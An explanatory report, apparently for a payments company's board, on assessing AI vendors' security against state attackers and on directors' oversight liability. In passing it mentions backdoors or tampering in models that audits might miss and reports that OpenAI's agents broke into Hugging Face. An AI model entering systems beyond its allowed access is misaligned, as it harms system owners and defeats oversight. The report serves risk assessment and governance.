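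In April 2025, TIME's *Exclusive Report* described an assessment by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. Gladstone visited one large data centre with former special forces personnel and interviewed officials and operators. It concluded that leading AI data centres were vulnerable to both theft and sabotage, and that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for six months to a year. This is one firm's work, and the public version omits the evidence needed to check that estimate. It concerns loss of service, which RAND's levels do not grade.

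### Safety frameworks and system cards

The easiest evidence for a customer to get is what vendors publish about themselves, including their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a vendor's policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks from its models, and it usually covers protecting the model weights. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

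A customer should first check which attackers the vendor does not promise to stop. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the security standard for its more dangerous models did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. It is unclear how many people this definition covered, but on a broad reading it could include cloud hosts' employees who handle the machines. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so a customer would have to check the current text.

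*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what twelve AI companies commit to in their safety frameworks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall at the time.

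Vague wording was one cause of the low scores. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Independent checks inside the companies were also scarce. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero.

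Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so these scores do not measure security directly, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also used a demanding benchmark that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. The frameworks deal with catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so a better score would not prove that a vendor protects its customers' records.

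A framework is still useful to Larkfield as a record of what the vendor has promised. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. Larkfield's security staff could keep dated copies and compare them with each revision. If the vendor drops a type of attacker from its security standard, the staff should tell the board.

Vendors also publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A system card mainly shows how the model behaved before release. It cannot show that nobody has altered the model since, and it usually says little about who can access the machines that hold customers' requests. The vendor also chooses what to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the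 exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

### Ordinary security certificates

A procurement team that asks about security will usually receive a certificate or auditor's report of the kind most software suppliers have. The two best known are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over the data it handles. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that the company has an organised system for managing information security.

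Unlike RAND's levels, these documents can cover the systems that store customers' data. A recent Type 2 report on the service Larkfield uses would give Larkfield reasonable evidence that the vendor removes former employees' access and reviews its logs. Such routine controls stop many ordinary attacks.

A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate is poor evidence that a vendor could resist a state-level adversary, because neither standard requires a company to withstand a simulated attack by an intelligence service. One of RAND's many SL3 measures is compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information held by contractors, or an equivalent. A company could meet that standard and still lack most of what SL3 requires, let alone SL4.

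A certificate may also not cover the systems that matter. Brundage and colleagues warn that a vendor can protect its public service well while leaving its training systems, weight storage or internal code much more exposed. They note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. An auditor who examined only the public service could truthfully report that it was secure, and a customer could wrongly conclude that the whole company was. An intruder in the training systems might tamper with the next model before it reached the audited service.

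Larkfield should therefore read the report's scope before the opinion. If the scope covers only the vendor's chat product, and Larkfield uses the programming interface or reaches the model through a cloud host, the opinion may not apply to Larkfield's data.

### Independent audits of AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose deeper audits, in which an outside auditor would get confidential access to a vendor's systems, records and staff, and would check its claims about safety and security. The audits would cover theft of user data and tampering as well as theft of models, so they fit a customer's concerns better than RAND's scale does.

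The proposal sorts audits by depth into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and actual practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
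| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice, basic failures of security controls | Problems in systems they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027 |
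| AAL-4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level measures how much confidence an audit supports, whereas a RAND security level measures how strong the defences are. An auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a vendor's security was only SL2, so a vendor that advertises "a high-assurance audit" without its conclusion tells customers very little about its security.

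At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, and their conclusions cover one system over a short period. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they examined is the one the company provides to customers. That check could help detect an undisclosed change to the model, which is one of Larkfield's worries, but it would not reveal a backdoor planted before the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

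Even the deeper audits, including those at AAL-3, could miss hardware that an intelligence service tampered with before the vendor bought it. Much of the difference between the audit levels concerns whether the vendor is deceiving the auditor, but an intelligence service might deceive them both.

Audits also go out of date quickly. A vendor can change a filter, connect a new tool or replace a model the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. For a customer, an audit's date and assumptions matter nearly as much as its result.

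Auditors are usually paid by the companies they examine, which could bias their findings. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and vendor, and, at AAL-3, payment from someone other than the vendor. Several of its authors have their own conflict of interest, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might carry out the audits. However, the authors also include academics, and a critic of the industry would agree with much of what the proposal says about the limits of the lower levels.

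### The objection that publishing details helps attackers

Vendors have good reason to keep some details of their security private. A document that named the software protecting the weights, or the hours when fewer staff watch the logs, would help an attacker plan. RAND accepts that AI organisations have security information they cannot responsibly share.

But a customer rarely needs that kind of detail. Larkfield needs to know whether a competent outsider examined the systems that handle its data, when they did so, and which attackers they think those systems could stop. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the vendor's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Investors rely on auditors' opinions about company accounts in a similar way, without seeing every invoice.

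The Gladstone report on data centres makes this separation by giving the estimated cost and effect of the $20,000 attack but leaving out the method. Anthropic similarly published a redacted version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), with a section explaining the scope of the redactions. The published version still says that Anthropic's defences would not stop the most capable attackers, which is more useful to a customer than a list of firewalls would have been.

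An audit creates some risk because a spy could also steal the details from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work on the vendor's premises or on monitored devices, and that each team see only part of the system. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Publishing the conclusion could also point attackers to the weakest vendor, although a capable intelligence service, unlike customers, can probably work that out for itself.

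Vendors therefore have good reason to keep technical details secret, but secrecy is a weak reason to withhold an independent assessor's conclusion about their security. If a vendor shares neither, Larkfield's board should treat its security against states as unproven.

### What the law requires vendors to publish or have audited

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised change or transfer. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The statute does not set a minimum level of security or include customers' data in its list of required topics.

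The developer may redact its published documents to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The penalty might encourage companies to word their frameworks cautiously, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one.

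New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would supply the independent check that SB 53 lacks. An audit of a vendor's policy on catastrophic risk might not cover the systems that store customers' requests, so a customer's lawyers should confirm what the auditors must examine.

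Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or mention RAND's scale, but it goes further than requiring providers to publish a security policy.

A provider can show that it complies by following the Act's Code of Practice. Under the Code, it states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code leaves more room for judgement about state attackers. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, after removing sensitive details. Larkfield's Irish subsidiary benefits from the regulator's scrutiny, but may never see the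 material the regulator reviewed.

In a separate report on how governments could strengthen AI developers' security, RAND studied compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors and identified four elements that make them work: capable institutions, clear security requirements, verification, and enforcement. California has enforcement but lets each company write its own security requirements and does not require an independent audit. The EU has a general requirement and a regulator to apply it. Neither gives customers an official statement that a vendor can withstand a particular class of attacker. California, New York and the EU also require vendors to report certain incidents to the authorities, which matters after an attack.

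The US federal government reviews some frontier models before release, but the reviews are voluntary and customers will probably see little of them. President Trump ordered a framework for these reviews in June 2026, and officials completed it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details after officials met AI companies on 4 August.

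### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

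1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
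4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might later make sense. They also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but the text does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two vendors could therefore both claim an independent audit after very different examinations.

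The larger problem for a customer worried about foreign spies is that the Accord's controls concern what a vendor's own models might do, a natural priority after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Accord treats cybersecurity as a dangerous ability that the company should monitor in its models. None of the four layers mentions theft of weights, customers' data or an intruder who tampers with a model. An auditor might examine these anyway, since stolen credentials or altered weights could defeat the controls, but the text does not require it.

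The four layers also don't require a vendor to show customers the auditor's findings, which go to the vendor's board committee. Reporting to the committee is still a useful change, because it makes named directors responsible for problems that might otherwise stay with engineers. A customer could at least ask the vendor whether the committee's remit includes protection against state-level adversaries.

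Some important suppliers did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. If Larkfield reached Claude through Amazon or Microsoft, the company running the machines would not have made the commitments that Anthropic made.

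By early December 2026, the public evidence that signatories were carrying out the Accord was mainly a set of deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reports that administration officials met the companies on 3 December. The White House said that the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would implement the internal controls, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dispatch did not name any auditor that a company had already hired.

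The government could add to these commitments. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or around the start of February 2027. Larkfield's directors need not wait for that report. Once the January deadlines pass, they can have management ask the vendor who its auditor is, whether the board committee has met, and whether the audit covers the systems that hold Larkfield's data.

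## The duty of oversight in company law

Larkfield's directors would be sensible to have management put those questions to the vendor. Larkfield is incorporated in Delaware, so it is mainly Delaware law that determines whether they have to, and whether they might owe damages if they don't. Directors won both of the leading Delaware cases about cyberattacks, even the one about a software supplier that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers.

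### Two ways to breach the duty

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and decide attentively, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act honestly in its interests. Delaware's courts treat a failure to oversee the company as a breach of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care, which makes the breach harder to prove.

Directors can breach the duty of oversight by never trying to set up a system that would bring the company's main risks to their attention. Lawyers call this an information-systems claim. If a system exists, directors can still breach the duty by consciously failing to monitor it or by ignoring its warnings, which is the basis for a red-flag claim. In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

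That knowledge is what the courts mean by bad faith here. A director acts in bad faith if he realises that the board hears nothing about a risk that could ruin the company and prefers not to find out. Skimming a report on the AI vendor and missing the important paragraph is only careless. In a recent suit against Boeing's directors, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the judge explained that even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something like recklessness, does not amount to bad faith (Zurn, 2026).

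Bad faith also matters because most large Delaware companies have a charter, or founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company statute allows this, but it does not let the charter excuse disloyalty or bad faith. If directors fail to prevent a disaster, an oversight claim may therefore be the only way to make them pay, and it succeeds only if they knew they were neglecting their duty.

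### How a shareholder's suit gets past the pleading stage

If an attack on the vendor costs Larkfield money, any claim against Larkfield's directors over the loss belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, so directors may have to decide whether it sues them. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit, meaning a suit on the company's behalf, but must first ask the board to sue or explain why asking would be futile. Asking is futile if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of being held liable.

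The shareholder must show this with specific facts at the start, before being able to question directors under oath. Most of those facts come from company records, which Delaware law allows shareholders to inspect for a proper purpose. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that changes to the inspection law in 2025 made formal board papers especially important.

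Many oversight suits end at this stage. A judge who lets one continue has decided only that the directors might be liable if the shareholder's account is true. But the company then faces an expensive case and may prefer to settle.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty takes its other name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. William Allen, then head of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reasonable reporting system exists. He also called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a legal news post. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach, set out the two kinds of breach and placed both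 under the duty of loyalty.

For years afterwards, judges dismissed nearly all of these claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim could survive. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The lower court dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and its managers reported regularly to the board on operations, as McCormick (2025) recounts in a later Delaware ruling, *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the board had no committee on food safety and heard about the subject only when managers chose to raise it. Directors themselves have to try to set up a system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, which for an ice cream maker include food safety.

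A 2023 ruling about McDonald's confirmed that officers, meaning a company's senior executives, also owe a duty of oversight, though normally only for their own area. Larkfield's finance chief would probably not be responsible for the AI vendor's security, but an officer in charge of technology would have to deal with a serious warning about it or report it to the chief executive or the board.

### Marriott

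Marriott bought the hotel company Starwood in 2016 and two years later discovered that hackers had broken into Starwood's reservation database. The breach exposed the data of up to 500 million guests. A pension fund that held Marriott shares sued the directors, and Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the case in October 2021. She held that the fund had brought some of its claims too late, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights Seriousness of Cybersecurity Concerns* (2021).

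The board had received updates on parts of Starwood's security that needed improvement. The fund argued that these were red flags, but Will disagreed. Managers were trying to fix the problems, and a failed attempt is generally not bad faith. According to *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, she saw the board's conduct as a "flawed effort" that did not amount to a deliberate failure to act.

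Will also found no sign that the directors had knowingly let Marriott break the law. Potter Anderson's *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson* quotes the decision's description of the company as the "victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". Blue Bell, by contrast, had made the contaminated food itself.

She did say that the harm from poor cybersecurity increasingly calls for directors to ensure their companies have suitable oversight systems. Law firms often quote that remark. In the same passage, she added that the growing threat does not make an oversight claim easier to bring, according to a 2022 memorandum by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

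### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds case is more relevant here because the company was a supplier and its attacker was a state. SolarWinds sells software that businesses and governments use to manage their computer networks, and it had about 320,000 customers. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in its main product, Orion, so customers installed the code themselves. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers. Two pension funds and two individual shareholders then sued the directors.

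The board had made its audit committee and its nominating and governance committee responsible for cybersecurity. According to Bessette, Biles and Lee, in *Chancery Court Decision Illuminates Contours of Director Oversight Liability*, managers briefed the governance committee on cyber threats in February 2019, but for 26 months neither committee reported to the full board on the subject. The shareholders also pointed to a weak password and a former employee's concerns about security, but they could not show that the directors knew of either.

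Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in September 2022. He did not accept that the February 2019 briefing was a red flag, because it described general threats and gave no sign of an imminent disaster. If anything, it was evidence that the directors were doing some oversight.

Glasscock found the information-systems claim stronger. He called the reporting "subpar" and said the silence should have concerned a prudent director. Even so, the board had assigned the subject to two genuine committees, and at least one had met and discussed it. A board that delegates oversight of a risk and then fails to ask for a report may be managing badly, but he would not infer from this that it had intentionally neglected its duty. He also took into account that the company was adjusting to being publicly traded and to the coronavirus pandemic.

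Glasscock had a more basic doubt, which he did not need to resolve. In earlier successful claims, the company itself had broken a law that the directors should have been watching over. Here, foreign criminals had attacked the company. It was unclear to him whether a crime by outsiders could ever be connected closely enough to directors' bad faith to make them liable. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in May 2023 for the reasons he had given, SC Media (2023) reported, so that question is still open. (The US securities regulator's case against SolarWinds was about what the company told investors.)

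If a state broke into the vendor, the immediate victim would be a company that Larkfield's board doesn't govern, so the connection between the directors and the crime would be even weaker than it was at SolarWinds. A shareholder could still blame the board, but only for how much Larkfield had exposed to the vendor, such as payment records or credentials.

### Breaking a law and misjudging a risk

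Glasscock's doubt comes from a distinction found in all these cases. A company may choose how much business risk to take, but it may not choose to break the law. A board that relies on one AI vendor because two would cost too much may be wrong, but a judge who knows the outcome cannot easily tell whether the decision was unreasonable when the board made it. If judges held directors liable for such decisions, directors might avoid worthwhile risks. These reasons do not excuse a board that knowingly lets the company break a safety law, even if breaking it is profitable.

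Glasscock wrote that, unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise, how much effort to spend on preventing crimes against the company is a question of business risk for the board to decide. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors handled a business risk so badly that they acted in bad faith, but he knew of no Delaware decision that had made directors liable on that basis alone. He accepted that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for SolarWinds, whose customers gave it access to their information, but did not treat that importance as creating a legal obligation.

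The shareholders cited cybersecurity guidance from the securities regulator and the New York Stock Exchange, but Glasscock held that neither was binding law on how to manage cyber risk. On that reasoning, Larkfield would not break the law by relying on a vendor below SL4, because RAND offered its levels only as guidance.

Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out in 2022 that a court might see cybersecurity as a central compliance risk in industries with binding cybersecurity rules. This could well apply to Larkfield, whose Irish subsidiary processes payments under EU law. A vendor problem that would be a business matter for a clothing retailer might put Larkfield in breach of a regulation. Even then, Larkfield's directors would have acted in bad faith only if they knew about the breach or knowingly avoided finding out.

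### Boeing and Teligent

Two recent cases involved companies under close safety regulation, so both concerned oversight of legal compliance. Boeing's directors won their case in August 2026, while a judge has let a claim against the directors of Teligent, a small maker of generic drugs, proceed towards trial.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. According to Debevoise, the claim survived a motion to dismiss in 2021 because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and a new safety committee. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off another 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and shareholders sued again.

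By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders could no longer claim that the board had no reporting system, so they used the reports as evidence instead. In 95 pages of their complaint, they described problems that managers had told the directors about, including an inexperienced workforce, defective parts from suppliers and debris left inside aircraft. Zurn was unconvinced, and reasoned that counting thorough reporting against directors would punish them for doing what the duty of oversight requires.

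She held that a warning is a red flag only if it reaches the directors and shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The need to act must be so clear that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty, and the harm that follows must resemble what the warning was about. She called most of the reports "yellow flags", since the debris, for example, had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

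The hardest example for Boeing was "stamping", in which employees certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Some certified steps incorrectly, and reports to a board committee said the problem had not meaningfully improved between 2021 and 2023. Zurn still saw no red flag, because the same reports described management's search for the causes, new training and simpler instructions. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues think she took a narrower view of red flags than other recent decisions. Her view is generous to directors, since the board knew that a compliance problem was persisting despite attempts to fix it.

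Teligent's board had almost nothing comparable. The company could not sell its drugs without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and between 2016 and 2021 the FDA sent it nine letters about its manufacturing and testing, most of them critical. Yet no board committee was responsible for FDA compliance, and the subject does not appear in the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings from 2017 to 2021. After an inspection in September 2016, the chief executive suggested adding a slide about it to a board presentation, but the chief scientific officer advised against doing so. The board does not appear to have discussed the FDA's concerns until more than a year later. Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

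In September 2025, McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, let the information-systems claim against the directors proceed, writing that the facts were "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". She dismissed the red-flag claim against the directors, because a board that learned only what managers chose to tell it had probably not understood how serious the letters were. The two kinds of claim often undermine each other, since evidence that directors heard nothing makes it harder to show that they ignored a warning. The chief executive and the chief scientific officer did know about the letters, so the red-flag claim against them survived. The finance chief left the case.

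In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, a letter to the lawyers dated 21 August, McCormick (2026) refused to let the remaining defendants seek an early judgment on the oversight questions because the facts were in dispute. Those defendants may still argue that the suit came too late. Nobody has yet found that Teligent's directors breached their duty.

The main difference between the two boards is that Boeing's had a working system for hearing about its central legal risk, while Teligent's allegedly did not. But Boeing's shareholders also had to show that asking the board to sue was futile. Teligent's bankruptcy administrator did not have to, because he sued in the company's own name. He therefore needed only a reasonably conceivable claim, and he could also read executives' emails. If an attack bankrupted Larkfield, its former directors might face a similarly well-informed opponent. The procedural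 advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Blue Bell's shareholders showed futility on much the same facts.

### Three versions of Larkfield's board

Suppose a state breaks into Larkfield's vendor, obtains the support agent's credentials and copies two million customers' payment records from Larkfield's database. Larkfield pays fines and loses large merchants, and its share price falls by a third. A shareholder inspects the board's papers and sues. The outcome of the suit depends on what the directors did before the attack.

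If the board never discussed the vendor, that alone probably would not make the directors liable. A court would ask whether the board had a system for hearing about important risks, and it would not expect that system to have covered every supplier. If Larkfield's audit committee received a cybersecurity report twice a year, its directors would be in a better position than SolarWinds' directors were, even if the AI vendor never came up.

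The directors would be in more danger if no committee was responsible for cybersecurity and the board heard about it only when executives chose to raise it. The shareholder would then compare Larkfield with Blue Bell and Teligent. The directors would reply that food safety and drug manufacturing are matters of legal compliance, while the choice of an AI supplier is a business decision. That reply might succeed for a company with few legal duties over its data. It is less likely to succeed for a payments company, because the board would also have had no way of knowing whether Larkfield was complying with the rules on protecting payment records.

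**The board discussed the vendor and accepted the risk.** The directors are safest in this case. Suppose management told them in January that outside assessors doubted the vendor could keep out a state, that no leading rival was clearly better, and that replacing the support agent would cost $4 million a year. The directors asked about limiting the agent's access, then decided to keep using it and review the matter in six months. A court would treat this as a business judgement, even if most security experts thought it was a poor one.

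The protection does not cover decisions that a board knows to be illegal. If Larkfield's lawyers had said that sending full payment histories to the vendor broke data protection law, the directors could not have continued on the grounds that the savings would outweigh a likely fine.

**The board received a specific warning and did nothing.** Suppose that in March the vendor told Larkfield that an intruder had reached the system where the vendor stored its customers' credentials. Larkfield's head of security told the directors that these included the key to Larkfield's payment database, and that replacing it would take the support agent offline for a week. The directors did not want the disruption before the quarterly results, so they left the key in place, and the attackers used it in May.

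This version is the most likely to create liability. The warning reached the directors, it described almost exactly what later happened, and the remedy was obvious and cheap compared with the harm. The warning therefore fits Zurn's description of a red flag much better than anything in the Boeing papers did. The directors' reason for waiting makes their position worse. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 case about Regions Bank, *Brewer v. Turner*, in which directors took a year and a half to end a practice they knew was illegal while they planned how to replace the income. McCormick held that the delay could support an inference of bad faith.

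Even then the shareholder might lose. Regions Bank's practice was illegal, whereas Larkfield's directors may only have exposed the company to someone else's crime, and Glasscock left open whether that is enough for liability. The claim would be much stronger if a law required Larkfield to secure the records and the directors had been told that leaving the key in place violated that law. If they had ordered the key replaced and the engineers had botched the job, the claim would be much weaker, because a failed attempt rarely amounts to bad faith.

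Unlike the vendor's message in March, the December 2026 newspaper report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3 described a general weakness. It named no intrusion and did not suggest that any customer was breaking the law, so it is probably a yellow flag. A board that read it and did nothing would be unwise, but a Delaware court would be unlikely to call that bad faith.

### How much directors' exposure is growing

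Law firms often tell boards that their exposure is growing, and AI gives them a new reason to say so. The general claim is partly true. Yim and colleagues, lawyers at Fried Frank, say that before the Boeing ruling the Court of Chancery had been letting oversight claims survive more often than it used to. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, also reports a rise in oversight claims, but adds that liability is rare where a company monitors its main risks and records what it does about them.

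More lawsuits do not necessarily mean that more directors pay. None of the decisions described here concerned AI, and directors won both of the cyber cases. The claims that survived in the Blue Bell, Boeing (2021), Teligent and Regions Bank cases all involved laws that the company itself had to obey. An AI vendor's weakness against foreign spies does not fit that pattern well unless it causes the customer itself to break the law.

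Law firms also have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell advice to worried boards. The same firms defend directors in court, though, and their accounts of the Boeing ruling are reassuring. A warning about liability may concern the company rather than its directors. A company can owe regulators and customers large sums after a breach without its directors owing anything, and the Rite Aid case that Cleary Gottlieb cites was an action against the company. For Larkfield's directors personally, the more realistic dangers are a long lawsuit, published emails and perhaps a settlement.

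### The duty of care in the UK and Australia

Directors in the UK and Australia can breach their duties through carelessness alone, so the law there is stricter on paper. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the director's role, and a director with special expertise must use it. Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 requires directors to act as a reasonable person would in the same position at the same company. Neither section mentions cybersecurity or suppliers.

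| | Delaware | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault needed for an oversight failure | Bad faith | Negligence | Negligence |
| Can the company's own rules excuse careless directors from damages? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can bring a case? | The company, or a shareholder who shows that asking the board is futile | The company, or a shareholder with the court's permission | The company, a shareholder with the court's permission, or the regulator |

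The biggest practical difference is that in Australia the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, can ask a court to fine or disqualify a director without waiting for a shareholder to sue. In the UK, shareholders rarely bring such claims, partly because they need the court's permission to continue a claim and any damages go to the company.

A board that never discussed the vendor would be at greater legal risk in the UK or Australia than in Delaware, because a court could simply ask whether reasonable directors would have raised the subject. They probably would have if the company sends its customers' payment records to an outside model. Australian law protects an informed business decision made in good faith, so a board that considered the risk and accepted it would still have a good defence. This protection extends to a decision not to act, but not to a failure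 to consider the vendor at all. The directors of Larkfield's Irish subsidiary also owe a duty of reasonable care under Irish law, which resembles UK law.

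## Regulations and codes that give cyber risk to the board

General company law leaves directors to judge how much attention cyber risk deserves. Some regulations list what the board itself must approve, supervise and learn. They apply only in certain industries and places, so two boards in the same corporate group can have quite different duties. Voluntary codes set out similar practices for other companies.

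### NIS2

NIS2, or *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important industries, such as energy, transport, health care and banking. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists and some smaller ones, such as a country's only provider of an essential service. Member states implement the directive through national legislation, so the details vary, and a state may set stricter rules.

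Article 20 requires members of the management body (EU law's term for the board or other people who direct a company) to approve the company's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. Members must also take training so that they can identify risks and assess how the company manages them.

The measures have to meet Article 21, which lists ten subjects, including incident handling, backups, access control and supply-chain security. The company must consider each direct supplier's particular vulnerabilities and the quality of its suppliers' products and security practices. The measures must also be proportionate to the risk, the company's size and the cost. A board could therefore approve an AI vendor that cannot keep out state attackers, provided the company had considered this weakness and limited what an intruder at the vendor could reach.

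Article 21 refers to "direct" suppliers, which leaves a gap. If a company reaches Claude through Amazon, its direct supplier is Amazon, and Anthropic is a fourth party. Article 21 does not expressly require the company to assess Anthropic separately, but the company must still manage risks to the systems it uses, and Claude is part of the service it buys from Amazon.

A company that breaks Article 21 faces a fine. For "essential" entities, mostly the larger organisations in the most critical sectors, national law must set the maximum fine to at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the remaining "important" entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 per cent.

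NIS2 introduces personal accountability for members of management bodies, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, but it leaves much of the detail to national law. Member states must make it possible to hold directors liable for the company's breaches of Article 21, but the directive sets no fine for directors. For essential entities only, regulators can also seek a temporary ban on a chief executive or legal representative, but not on an ordinary non-executive director. They can do so only after weaker measures have failed and the company has missed a deadline, and the ban ends once the company complies.

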